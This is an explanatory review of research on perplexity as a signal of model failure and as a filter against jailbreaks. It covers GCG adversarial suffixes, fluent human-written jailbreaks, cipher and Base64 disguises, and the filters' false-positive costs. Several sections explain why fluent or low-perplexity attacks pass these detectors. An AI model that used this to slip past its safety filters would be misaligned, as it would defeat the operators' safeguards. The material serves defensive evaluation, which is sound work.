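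The follow-up paper, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), found the same pattern in a milder form in OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. The model's accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It was much less sensitive to how common a task was, but sometimes used more tokens on rare tasks. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second task. The paper did not test input probability again, so it doesn't show whether reasoning training changed the effect of unusual prompts.

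These results weaken the case for predicting failure from the prompt. The probability of the correct answer was the better predictor, but an operator can't compute it without knowing the correct answer.

### Individual maths problems

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test on newer models. Six Qwen and Llama models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, made 16 attempts at each problem drawn from a set of about 17,000 maths questions. Problems with higher perplexity were harder on average. The rank correlation between a problem's perplexity and its share of correct attempts was between −0.17 and −0.23, and was statistically significant for all six models.

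The correlation is still weak. If perplexity and success rate followed a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of −0.2, the problem with the higher perplexity would be the harder one in about 57% of random pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. The difference would be obvious between large groups. The fifth of problems with the lowest perplexity would have an average success rate about 0.6 standard deviations above that of the fifth with the highest. With 3,400 problems in each fifth, chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large.

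Sun and colleagues used perplexity at the group level, training models on low-perplexity problems first and gradually moving to high-perplexity ones. They also gave more weight to answers in which the model was uncertain. On average, their method matched or beat training on randomly chosen problems, and it needed 37–63% fewer generated answers. It could work even if the difficulty of many problems was misjudged, because a problem that was harder than its perplexity suggested wasted only a little computation.

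The model's next-token entropy on a prompt, which doesn't depend on the token that actually follows, also seems to predict accuracy poorly. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between the two.

### The perplexity of answers

Perplexity can also mislead when it measures a model's answers instead of its prompts. In the copying proof by Veličković and colleagues, changing one symbol in a long enough input barely changes the model's output probabilities, so the model wrongly keeps producing the original pattern. Averaging the loss then hides the error. If the one changed symbol has a loss of 10 and the other 999 have a loss of almost 0, the mean loss is about 0.01 and the perplexity is 1.01.

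Averaging is not the only problem. Veličković and colleagues also considered a model that answers yes-or-no questions and always gives its chosen answer the same probability c. If it is right in a share a of cases, its mean loss is:

`mean loss = −a · log c − (1 − a) · log(1 − c)`

The table applies this formula to three invented models.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Mean loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
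| 80% | 80% | 0.50 | 1.65 |
| 90% | 60% | 0.55 | 1.74 |
| 85% | 99% | 0.70 | 2.01 |

The least accurate model has the lowest perplexity. The second model has a higher perplexity because it is underconfident, and the third because each of its errors adds a lot to its loss. A model can therefore become more accurate and still get a worse perplexity if its confidence grows faster than its accuracy.

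Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to detect whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, using strings of up to 16 bits. They saved a copy of the model every 100 steps during the 5,000-step training run, then tested the copies on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 128 bits. On the shorter strings, the correlation between the logarithm of perplexity and performance was −0.94, so perplexity was an excellent guide to which copies performed best. On the 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, meaning that copies with higher perplexity tended to perform better. The copy that performed best on these strings had one of the worst perplexities and was also one of the most confident.

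This experiment concerns the perplexity of correct answers, which can't be computed without an answer key. It doesn't test whether a prompt's perplexity shows that the prompt is unfamiliar. Prompt perplexity might not have helped here either, because if the bits are random, even a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 2 on them, whether the string has 16 bits or 128.

The correlation between a model's perplexity and its accuracy also depends on how a test scores answers. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) reports a correlation of magnitude 0.77 for HellaSwag, where the model's answer is the ending whose words it finds most probable, and 0.20 for BoolQ, where the answer is a single token. The probability of a whole ending is calculated from token losses, as perplexity is, so some of the higher correlation comes from the scoring method itself.

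### Averages and single prompts

An average over thousands of prompts can reveal a change too small to detect in any one of them. Suppose the logarithm of perplexity varies between ordinary prompts with a standard deviation of 0.8, and a change in use raises its average by 0.05. A new prompt would have a higher perplexity than an old one only 52% of the time. But the average over 10,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.008, so a rise of 0.05 would be easy to detect. That would be a good reason to read some recent prompts and find out what had changed.

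This works only if the change moves the average. In LENS, MAUVE detected shifts between samples of 1,000 prompts whose average perplexities were close to the baseline, so perplexity missed the shifts even though the samples were large enough to detect them. Opposite changes can also cancel out. If half of an operator's new users send templates and the other half send code with strange variable names, the average may stay the same. Comparing the full distribution of scores, for example by counting how many new prompts fall into each tenth of the old range, would reveal this change, but not one that left the distribution the same.

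The links these experiments found between prompt perplexity and failure across different requests are much too weak to judge a single prompt. Suppose a model fails on 10% of prompts, and perplexity is related to failure about as strongly as in the maths experiment. If an operator flags the 5% of prompts with the highest perplexity, about 19% of the flagged prompts will be failures. Among 10,000 prompts, the operator would flag 500 and catch about 95 of the 1,000 failures. That may be worthwhile if a flag only sends the answer to a reviewer, but a flag would be a poor reason to refuse the request, since about four out of five flagged prompts would have received a good answer.

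Individual token losses can help a reviewer interpret a high score. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) proposes a test that takes a correct and an incorrect prompt differing in a few key words, and measures how much of the difference in perplexity comes from those words. A reviewer rarely has such a pair, but can still check whether the loss is concentrated in a misspelt name or in the part of the request that the answer depends on.

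An operator who wants to know whether answers are getting worse has to grade some of them. Grading only the answers to high-perplexity prompts would miss the kind of failure that LENS found among new user groups, so at least part of the sample should be random.

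## How well do perplexity filters catch adversarial suffixes, and what do they cost ordinary users?

Perplexity filters catch nearly all of the unreadable suffixes that search programs produced in 2023. In one early test on five chat models, at most 1% of the prompts with such suffixes got past the filter. But the same filters also blocked 6–9% of ordinary instructions. Attacks are probably so rare in most traffic that nearly every blocked prompt would be harmless.

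### Why the suffixes are unreadable

Most tests use GCG, an attack published in 2023 that searches for a string of tokens to make the target model more likely to comply with a harmful request. It selects strings only for that effect, not for grammar or meaning. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ strings of 20 tokens. If ordinary prose has an entropy of 3 nats per token, only about 10²⁶ of those strings are typical prose, so the search will almost certainly end in gibberish.

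Gibberish has a high loss because each token has little to do with the ones before it. Suppose a gibberish suffix has 20 tokens with a mean loss of 9 and follows a 12-token request with a mean loss of 4. The whole prompt then has a mean loss of 7.125 and a perplexity of about 1,240, compared with 55 for the request alone.

The filter doesn't need to detect whether a request is harmful. A chat model's training should make it refuse a harmful request written in plain words, and a suffix that overcomes the refusal also raises the prompt's perplexity, which the filter can detect.

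### Tests on five chat models

Jain and colleagues tested filters on five chat models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, using each model to score its own prompts. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the attacked prompts on ChatGLM and none on the other four models. The filter with 10-token windows blocked every attacked prompt on all five models. The table shows how often the attacks worked without a filter, and how many ordinary instructions each filter blocked. The instructions came from AlpacaEval, a collection for comparing chat models.

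| Model | Attacks that worked without a filter | Benign prompts blocked, whole prompt | Benign prompts blocked, 10-token windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 70% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 4% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 12% | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 52% | 6.3% | 8.9% |

All the harmful requests without suffixes passed because the threshold was set to the highest score among them, so this isn't evidence of a low false positive rate. Most of the false alarms on AlpacaEval probably occurred because its prompts are more varied than the harmful requests, which are short, plainly worded instructions in a similar style.

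A higher threshold would have blocked fewer ordinary instructions. Recall was nearly perfect, so a higher threshold might still have caught most attacks, but Jain and colleagues don't report recall at other thresholds. They call perplexity filtering on its own "heavy-handed" and consider dropping one in ten benign queries untenable.

With the search methods of 2023, attackers who also tried to keep perplexity low succeeded much less often. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) found that stronger attacks could retain most of their success at low perplexity, in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*.

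### Adding the length of the prompt

Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 prompts generated by GCG. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000, and all the prompts they counted as real attacks were above 200.

A small group of the machine-made prompts had a perplexity below 18. These prompts still ended in the placeholder that the search starts from, a row of exclamation marks, which is easy to predict because it is repetitive. The placeholder did no harm in tests, and Alon and Kamfonas didn't count these prompts as attacks.

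For comparison, they scored about 175,000 benign prompts from seven collections, including reading-comprehension questions, programming instructions and conversations with GPT-4. Some of these scored ten times higher than the attacks, so no threshold could separate the two groups completely.

Many of the benign prompts with extreme scores were very short, whereas an attack contains a complete request followed by a long suffix. A perplexity of 5,000 is therefore much more suspicious in a 40-token prompt than in a 3-token one, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier on both perplexity and token count. It combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

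They judged detectors by F2, a score that combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

`F2 = 5 · precision · recall / (4 · precision + recall)`

The formula gives more weight to recall. A detector with 90% recall and 50% precision scores 78%, while one with 50% recall and 90% precision scores 55%.

| Detector | F2 on all test prompts | F2 without human-written jailbreaks |
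|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
| Classifier using perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

The test set had 359 GCG attacks and about 26,000 benign prompts, so we can estimate error counts from these scores. The threshold of 400 must have caught almost every GCG attack and caused roughly 270 false alarms. The threshold of 1,000 missed about 25 attacks and caused around 50 false alarms. The classifier missed four attacks and caused at most one or two false alarms. For this mixture of prompts, using length as well as perplexity removed nearly all the false alarms without reducing recall.

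That result may depend on how uniform the attacks were. They all came from one program and consisted of a short request followed by a suffix of similar length. An attack hidden at the end of a long report would be longer than the attacks the classifier was trained on, and the report would also dilute the suffix's effect on perplexity. The attacks also shared 67 requests, with about 20 suffixes for each. Alon and Kamfonas don't mention whether they kept all the attacks that shared a request on the same side of the split between training and test data. If they didn't, most of the test requests also appeared in the training data.

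The classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in the test set, which are fluent and have perplexities like those of ordinary prompts. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) likewise report in *Breaking the Assumptions* that a perplexity filter flagged none of 100 fluent jailbreak prompts at any of five thresholds.

Alongside its threshold for high-perplexity prefixes and suffixes, NVIDIA offers a rule for catching long text that is easy to predict. The rule divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags the prompt if the result is above 89.79. On NVIDIA's test data, it caught 31.19% of jailbreaks and flagged 7.44% of other prompts. The false alarms included many prompts that read like an operator's standing instructions to a chatbot. Long, fluent text is common in harmless use, so it is weak evidence of an attack.

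### Suffixes that read more like text

Several newer attack methods search for suffixes that are both effective and readable. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested filters on 1,012 attacks from GCG and four other methods, most of which are designed to produce fluent text. They computed the scores with six chat models. With the best window length for each model, windowed perplexity had an AUROC between 77% and 91%. The best length was one token for two models, 10 for three and 15 for one.

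Whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 46% and 51%, which is close to chance. This was almost inevitable because Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose benign prompts to match the perplexities of the more fluent attacks. Their test shows that measuring perplexity over windows of the prompt adds information when the whole-prompt score has none, but it doesn't measure how well the whole-prompt score would do on ordinary traffic.

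An AUROC of 77–91% is low for a filter that has to run on every message. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a filter with a 1% false positive rate would catch only about 10% of attacks at an AUROC of 77%, and 33% at 91%. The benign prompts were harder than usual to classify because half came from a multilingual collection of questions. Recall might therefore be better on an English-language service, but it would still be far below the near-perfect recall of the 2023 tests.

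### Filters that need no neural network

Some filters look for strange text by counting. Boreiko and colleagues built a table of how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in about a trillion tokens of text, including web pages, books, code and Reddit posts. The table gives a simple estimate of the next token's probability:

`p(next token | previous token) = count of the pair / count of the previous token`

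The filter's model counts pairs of tokens and adds one to every count so that an unseen pair doesn't have a probability of zero. The filter then computes perplexity in a rolling window of eight tokens and rejects a prompt if any window exceeds 38,276. This threshold was set to let through 99.9% of ordinary text, and it also let through 99.9% of the prompts in a separate collection of instructions. The threshold can't be compared with the GPT-2 figures, because a model that uses only one previous token predicts much less well.

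This filter reduced the success of unmodified GCG attacks to practically zero. It needs only a table lookup for each token, so it can run without a graphics processor, and a reviewer can see which token pairs caused a rejection. It might reject a sensible phrase whose words rarely occur together, but the threshold is high enough that most of a window has to look odd before the filter rejects it.

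The filter in *Broken-Token* measures characters per token and doesn't use probabilities. In the paper's example, GPT-4o's tokeniser splits a 613-character passage of plain English into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a cipher shifts each letter three places along the alphabet, the passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

The test used about 20,000 English prompts, each disguised in five ways, including reversed text, a letter-shift cipher and Base64 (a standard way to write data as letters and digits). The best thresholds for four current tokenisers ranged from 2.69 to 2.92 characters per token, with accuracy between 99.1% and 99.9%. The filter worked on texts as short as about three tokens. Perplexity computed with three small recent models didn't clearly separate the disguised prompts from the originals. Low entropy may be part of the reason, since one of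 the disguises writes text as zeros and ones, which leaves few possibilities for each next token.

The test covered ciphers and encodings but no GCG suffixes. The filter may do poorly on those, because the GCG search builds them from tokens in the tokeniser's vocabulary, many of which are whole words. A suffix could therefore have a normal number of characters per token and still make no sense. The benign prompts were in English and came mostly from collections of instructions and questions, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how often the filter would wrongly flag source code, long numbers or web addresses.

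Chinese and Arabic need an extra step, because they have few characters per token even in ordinary writing. *Broken-Token* proposes also running the text through GPT-2's older tokeniser. That tokeniser often splits a single Chinese character into several meaningless fragments, and decoding each fragment separately produces more characters than the original text had. The ratio of decoded to original characters identifies text in such scripts, so the filter can treat it differently. The paper doesn't test whether the filter could then detect disguised Chinese or Arabic.

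Checking a prompt that mixes plain and disguised text requires a sliding window, for the same reason that perplexity filters use one. The paper shows a five-token window on one mixed prompt but gives no false positive rate for it. That rate would probably be higher than for whole prompts, because a long prompt contains many windows that could each be flagged by mistake.

### Ordinary prompts that score high

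Alon and Kamfonas found that the benign prompts with high perplexity were single words and short phrases from conversations, particularly ones that contained languages other than English, mathematical expressions, programming code, misspelt English or irregular symbols. Chatbot users routinely send all of these. A student's pasted equation or a programmer's pasted error message may have higher perplexity under GPT-2 than an attacker's prompt.

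Some short replies in the conversations with GPT-4 had no score, including "yes", "continue", "thanks" and "389". This is probably because each is a single token, which has no loss to average unless the program inserts a start token. In most programming languages, an undefined number is neither above nor below a threshold, so a filter that blocks scores above the threshold would let "yes" through, while one that accepts only scores below it would block "yes". Scoring the reply with the earlier conversation as context would give it a defined score, usually a low one because "yes" is a predictable answer to many questions.

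Perplexity filters can reject plainly worded requests much more often in some languages than in others. Boreiko and colleagues translated 300 harmful but plainly worded requests into 12 languages and ran their token-pair filter on them. In English, the filter rejected only one of the 300.

| Language | Rejected | Language | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish | 68.7% | German | 29.0% |
| Hungarian | 60.3% | Spanish | 26.3% |
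| Polish | 52.3% | Turkish | 17.3% |
| Czech | 51.7% | Russian | 1.0% |
| French | 37.7% | Japanese | 0.3% |
| English | 0.3% | Chinese, Korean | 0.0% |

Boreiko and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to grammar, because languages such as Finnish and Hungarian have many forms of each word, which makes a given pair of tokens less common. This can't explain why Russian did so much better than French. The Llama 2 tokeniser may explain some of the difference. Its vocabulary is mostly English, so it tends to split other scripts into single characters or bytes, and the common pairs of those occur often even in a small sample of a language. The filter rejected more than a third of the French requests, even though it passed 99.9% of mostly English text.

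An overall false positive rate can hide this. Suppose 95% of a service's messages are in English and 5% are in French, and the filter rejects harmless messages at the rates in the table. It would reject about 2.2% of all messages, but 87% of the rejected messages would be in French. The filter would block about four of every ten messages a French speaker sent.

Separate thresholds for each language would spread the false alarms more evenly. But a higher threshold for French could let more suffixes through, because a mostly English filter would flag only those with higher perplexity than it assigns to ordinary French. A scoring model that predicts French well would avoid this trade-off, but it would take more computation than a table lookup.

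### How many flags are real

The number of false alarms depends on how much harmless traffic the filter checks. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks, and a filter catches every attack. At the average false positive rate of 6.3% from the five-model test, the filter also flags about 63,000 harmless prompts, so only about one flag in 630 is a real attack. The table repeats the calculation for the other filters.

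| Filter | False positive rate | Harmless prompts flagged | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-token windows, five-model test | 8.9% | 89,000 | 1 in 890 |
| Whole prompt, five-model test | 6.3% | 63,000 | 1 in 630 |
| Token pairs | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 11 |
| NVIDIA's prefix and suffix rule | 0.04% | 400 | 1 in 5 |

The rates come from different collections of harmless text, so the table can't be used to rank the filters. For half of the flagged prompts to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to be 0.01%, or one harmless prompt in 10,000. An operator would need to score several hundred thousand harmless prompts to measure a rate that low, because 10,000 would produce only one false alarm on average.

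The share of prompts that are attacks matters just as much. If 4.2% of the million prompts were attacks, about 41% of the prompts flagged by a filter with a 6.3% false positive rate would be attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues used that 4.2% share in one of their tests because 3–10% of the prompts in large logs of real use are toxic or unsafe. But most toxic prompts don't contain a machine-made suffix, so the share of suffix attacks in ordinary traffic is probably much lower.

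An individual user would notice even a moderate false positive rate. If each harmless message had an independent 6.3% chance of triggering the filter, someone who sent ten messages would have a 48% chance of being blocked at least once. In practice, blocks would be concentrated among people who write code or use languages other than English, and many English speakers with ordinary questions would never see one.

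### Checking flagged prompts instead of blocking them

Jain and colleagues suggest using perplexity to decide which prompts should go through another defence. One defence they tested uses a second model to paraphrase the prompt, which usually removes the suffix and keeps the request. Paraphrasing reduced the success rate of attacks on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same as for harmful requests without a suffix. On Guanaco, it reduced the rate from 96% to 33%, compared with 31% without a suffix. It did little for Alpaca, which complied with 95% of the harmful requests even without a suffix.

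Paraphrasing every prompt made answers to harmless instructions about 10–15% worse on AlpacaEval. If a filter sent only 6.3% of harmless prompts to the paraphraser, and the loss on those prompts were the same, the average loss would be below 1%. The loss on the flagged prompts might be larger, however, because they would include much of the code and mathematics, where a small change of wording can change the meaning.

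A flagged prompt can also go to a guard model. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested Llama Guard, a language model that Meta trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, on a stream of 17,297 prompts that included 724 suffix attacks. The first version of Llama Guard caught 85% of the attacks and took 0.55 seconds per prompt. Of the prompts it flagged, 77% were attacks, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 1.1% of the harmless prompts.

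Suppose the service with 100 attacks in a million prompts sends its 63,000 flagged prompts to this guard and blocks only those that the guard also classifies as unsafe. If the guard's error rates are the same on these prompts, the service blocks about 700 harmless prompts and 85 attacks, so about one block in nine is correct, compared with one in 630 with the perplexity filter alone. Running the guard on the flagged prompts takes about 10 hours of computation, compared with 153 hours for the full million. The guard misses the other 15 attacks, and it never checks fluent jailbreaks that pass the perplexity filter.

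Alshaalan and Rodrigues found that using windowed perplexity to decide which prompts in their stream the guard should check cut calls to Llama Guard's first version by 18% and to its second by 14%. Their entropy-based method cut calls by 42% and 34%, with about the same overall accuracy. They had deliberately filled the stream with high-perplexity harmless prompts, so the reductions might be larger on ordinary traffic.

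Jain and colleagues also suggest using flags to identify malicious users. Someone who tries many suffixes will trigger the filter repeatedly, whereas an ordinary user with a 6.3% chance of a flag per message would expect only one or two flags in 20 messages. But a programmer or a French speaker could also trigger it repeatedly, so counting flags would single out people already affected by its false positives. An operator would need to read some of the flagged messages before acting against an account.

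The filter can add a noticeable delay and can fail silently. In NVIDIA's tests, its filter, run as a separate service, took an average of 115 milliseconds on a graphics processor and about two seconds without one. If the service is unreachable, NVIDIA's software lets the request through without returning an error to the caller. The chatbot stays available, but an operator who doesn't monitor the filter may not notice that it has stopped checking prompts.

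## Why do fluently worded new requests pass these detectors?

A new request can still have low perplexity if its wording is fluent. Usually the new part is the combination of ideas, which raises the loss on a few tokens at most, and averaging over all the tokens hides the increase. This applies both to harmless requests and to jailbreaks that people write in ordinary prose.

### How little a rare request adds to the score

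Suppose people make one request R times less often than another, but word the two in equally many ways and at the same length. A perfect model would give each wording of the rarer request a probability R times lower, so its total loss would be log R higher. Perplexity spreads this extra loss over all T tokens of the prompt, which multiplies the perplexity by:

`R^(1/T)`

| Prompt length | 1,000 times rarer | A million times rarer | A billion times rarer |
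|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.82 |
| 100 tokens | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.23 |
| 400 tokens | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.05 |

In a 100-token prompt, making the request a million times rarer raises the perplexity by only 15%. The perplexities of two ordinary prompts to the same service can easily differ by a factor of two, mostly because one is worded less predictably (the entropy part of the loss). A better scoring model wouldn't help, because the figures in the table are already for a perfect one.

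Poor spelling has a much larger effect because it raises the loss throughout the prompt. If it adds an average of 2 nats per token, it multiplies the perplexity by 7.4, however long the prompt is.

A perfect model of past requests would assign zero probability, and therefore infinite loss, to a request that nobody has ever made. But a real model has to leave some probability for any word that might fit, because people constantly write sentences that aren't in its training data. Even a very unexpected word usually adds only about 10 nats to the total loss, roughly the loss from guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens. In a 100-token prompt, that raises the perplexity by about 11%.

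### Three requests for a scarf

The token losses below are invented. Each word is treated as one token, although a real tokeniser would split many of the misspelt words. The second request is a version of the prime-factor scarf, and the third is the same request with eight words misspelt.

- Common request: `Please 4.0, write 2.5, a 0.8, knitting 6.5, pattern 0.4, for 0.6, a 0.5, plain 4.5, scarf 1.5, in 1.7, garter 1.5, stitch 0.1`
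- New request: `Please 4.0, write 2.5, a 0.8, knitting 6.5, pattern 0.4, for 0.6, a 0.5, scarf 1.6, whose 5.0, rows 2.2, show 3.0, the 1.0, prime 7.5, factors 0.8, of 0.2, the 0.9, row 1.5, number 0.6`
- New request, misspelt: `Plese 9.0, rite 7.5, a 1.2, kniting 9.5, patern 5.0, for 0.7, a 0.6, scarf 2.0, hoose 10.0, rows 3.5, sho 7.0, the 1.3, prime 7.8, facters 6.0, of 0.3, the 1.0, row 1.6, numbr 5.0`

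| Request | Tokens | Total loss | Perplexity | Highest 10-token window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 12 | 24.6 | 7.8 | 10 |
| New | 18 | 39.6 | 9.0 | 17 |
| New, misspelt | 18 | 79.0 | 81 | 134 |

The last two requests are equally new because they ask for the same thing, but the misspellings multiply the perplexity by nine. Without the misspellings, the new request's perplexity differs from the common one's by 16%. The score therefore ranks the three requests by their wording. The misspellings add 39.4 nats in total, and a request would have to be about 10¹⁷ times rarer for rarity alone to add that much.

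The most surprising word in the new request is "prime", with a loss of 7.5. The common request also has a surprising word, "knitting", because the scoring model can't predict what a user will ask about. Windowed perplexity differs slightly more between the two requests, but a score of 17 is far below any usable threshold. An alarm for single tokens with a loss above 7 would catch "prime", but it would also flag many surnames.

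A careful explanation can lower a new request's perplexity even further. If the user had already discussed prime numbers and the scoring model's input included that conversation, "prime" might have a loss of 2 instead of 7.5. The perplexity would then be 6.6, below that of the common request.

Whether letting the scarf request through is an error depends on the detector's purpose. A filter for attacks should let it through. But an operator who wants to know when users ask for something the system has never handled would miss it and get alarms about misspellings instead.

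### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

Models may do worse on unfamiliar requests even when the wording is plain. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reasoning or Reciting?* by changing a rule in each of 11 familiar tasks. For example, they asked models to add two-digit numbers in base 9 instead of base 10, to work with a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped.

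GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 all did consistently worse under the changed rules. In arithmetic, accuracy sometimes fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models were also asked easier questions, such as which number follows another in base 9, to check that they had understood the new rule. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly, so misreading the instructions can't explain most of its errors.

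Accuracy depended partly on how common the changed rule was. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers often use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. When GPT-4 had to place chords on guitars with altered tunings, it did best with drop D, a popular alternative. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of addition narrowed the gap but left it large for bases 9, 11 and 16. McCoy and colleagues cite a related 2022 finding that models were much better at arithmetic when the numbers were common in pretraining data.

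Some of the drop may have other causes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 may be harder because it has an extra digit, and that finding a note in a melody may take an extra step when the melody is in an unusual key.

Wu and colleagues don't use prompt perplexity in their main analysis, but it would probably be of little help. An addition question in base 9 can be word for word the same as one in base 10, except for the base number. If "9" had a loss 4 nats higher than "10" in a 60-token prompt, the prompt's perplexity would be only 7% higher. Perplexity might rank the bases correctly, since "base 16" is probably more predictable to a model than "base 11", but the difference would be far too small to stand out among ordinary prompts. Wu and colleagues published their prompts, so anyone with an open-weight model could check this.

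Those models are old, but newer ones also have trouble with changed assumptions. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on open-ended questions about what would follow from a counterfactual premise. All six were far from perfect and did better on scientific and technical scenarios than on others.

### Familiar problems in unfamiliar programming languages

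A model can solve a problem in one programming language and fail at the same problem in another. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) contains 80 short programming problems written in plain English, such as adding two numbers or counting primes. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. When asked for the same programs in five deliberately strange languages, none of the five models tested scored above 11.2% in any of them, even with several attempts and feedback from running the code.

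Sharma and Chopra estimated how unfamiliar each programming language was by counting the public GitHub projects tagged with its name. Python had 684,596, Brainfuck had 2,028 and Shakespeare had 11. Their main analysis doesn't use prompt perplexity. In an ordinary chat, a request for a Brainfuck program might differ from a request for a Python program by one word.

The test prompts also included each language's documentation, which could have raised their perplexity but probably would not have ranked the languages correctly by rarity. Shakespeare is about 180 times rarer than Brainfuck by the GitHub count, but its documentation would probably have lower perplexity, because Shakespeare programs read like dialogue from a play while Brainfuck programs use only eight punctuation symbols.

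A few months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave coding agents the same problems in four of the five languages (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, 2026). The agents could edit files, run their programs any number of times, and submit up to three answers per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%, but Kimi K2.5 solved 11.3%.

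The two strongest agents often avoided writing directly in the strange languages. For Brainfuck, they wrote Python programs that produced the code. When the team forbade this, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 to 29 out of 80, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27.

A given scoring model would assign each problem statement the same perplexity regardless of which agent received it or what tools the agent had, so even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity couldn't have predicted which agents would fail. Results on familiar work wouldn't have helped much either. The six agents that Sharma and colleagues tested scored between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in popular Python projects, but their scores on the strange languages ranged from 11.3% to 99.7%.

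### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

Fluent jailbreaks also get low scores, and Alon and Kamfonas's classifier caught none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks in its test set. In a larger test in 2026, Pratap and colleagues tried 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from more than 40 public sources, on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. They ran a perplexity-based filter at five thresholds, which gave 3,000 records.

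The filter flagged nothing, although an automated judge classed 346 of the 3,000 responses as successful jailbreaks. People checked a sample of the judge's labels.

The test's 3,000 records reuse the same 100 prompts, so they provide less evidence than 3,000 different prompts would. A prompt that stays below the lowest threshold also stays below the other four, so the extra thresholds add no evidence. A filter that caught 3% of such prompts would still miss all of a random sample of 100 about one time in 20, so the result is compatible with a catch rate of up to about 3%. With 3,000 different prompts, that limit would be about 0.1%.

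Even with no defence, four of the six models refused every prompt, while Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56. Those two models accounted for 315 of the 346 successful jailbreaks in the filter test.

Phi-4's success rate fell from 24% without the filter to 11% with it, and Gemma 4's rose from 0% to 5%. The filter flagged nothing, so it can't have caused either change. The runs must have differed in some other way, perhaps through randomness in the models' answers. The paper also says that a heuristic filtered 803 of the records without any score above the threshold, but doesn't explain what happened to them.

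The audit by Pratap and colleagues is indirect evidence about Alon and Kamfonas's filter because it tested a variant. Alon and Kamfonas compared the perplexity of the whole prompt with a threshold of 400 or 1,000. Pratap and colleagues used what they call a token-ratio detector, with 10-token windows and thresholds from 2 to 10. Nearly any 10 tokens of ordinary text have a perplexity above 2, so these thresholds must apply to a different quantity, which their paper doesn't define.

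Pratap and colleagues go further and conclude that no threshold could work without discarding most harmless traffic, because the attacks have lower perplexity than the average harmless prompt. They report no scores for harmless prompts, so readers can't check this. They also define the jailbreaks they study partly as prompts with perplexity in the range of ordinary text, so a perplexity filter is bound to do badly on any prompts that fit the definition.

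If the attacks reliably scored below harmless prompts, an operator could flag low scores instead. NVIDIA's rule for long, predictable text does something similar, but it missed most jailbreaks. More likely, the two groups' scores overlap heavily, which would also leave no useful threshold. Plotting both groups' scores would show which is true for this collection.

The prompts are long enough to make heavy overlap in perplexity plausible. In a test of another defence, deleting the last 10% of a prompt removed 39.6 tokens on average, so the prompts must average about 400 tokens. At that length, a request a million times rarer than another has a perplexity only 4% higher.

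Other defences did little better against these prompts. The average success rate across the six models was 13.3% without a defence, and between 10.7% and 16.0% with each of the five defences that the team tested on single messages, including the perplexity filter. Choosing a model that refused the prompts lowered the success rate far more than adding any of these defences. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) reports growing interest in attacks that use low-perplexity text, because many defences filter text with high perplexity.

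### What the filters' designers claimed

The researchers who proposed perplexity filters stated this limit from the start. Alon and Kamfonas reported among their main findings that their method failed on human-written jailbreaks, and wrote that it would not be relevant to attacks with the same perplexity as human text. Jain and colleagues studied only attacks optimised by a program, and described gibberish as typical of those attacks when nothing constrains the search. Pratap and colleagues accept this limit and call their own result a failure of deployment, since the filter was never designed for fluent prompts.

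A filter with this limit can still make attacks harder. Instead of sending whatever a search program produces, readable or not, an attacker has to find or write a fluent prompt, or use a search that also keeps perplexity low. Jain and colleagues argue that a defence is worth having if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs, even if a determined attacker could eventually get past it. When they simulated attackers who knew about the windowed filter and tried to evade it, the filter still blocked about 80% of the attempts.

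They warned that better search programs might remove this advantage. Windowed perplexity performs worse on newer, more readable suffixes, which suggests that the advantage is already shrinking.

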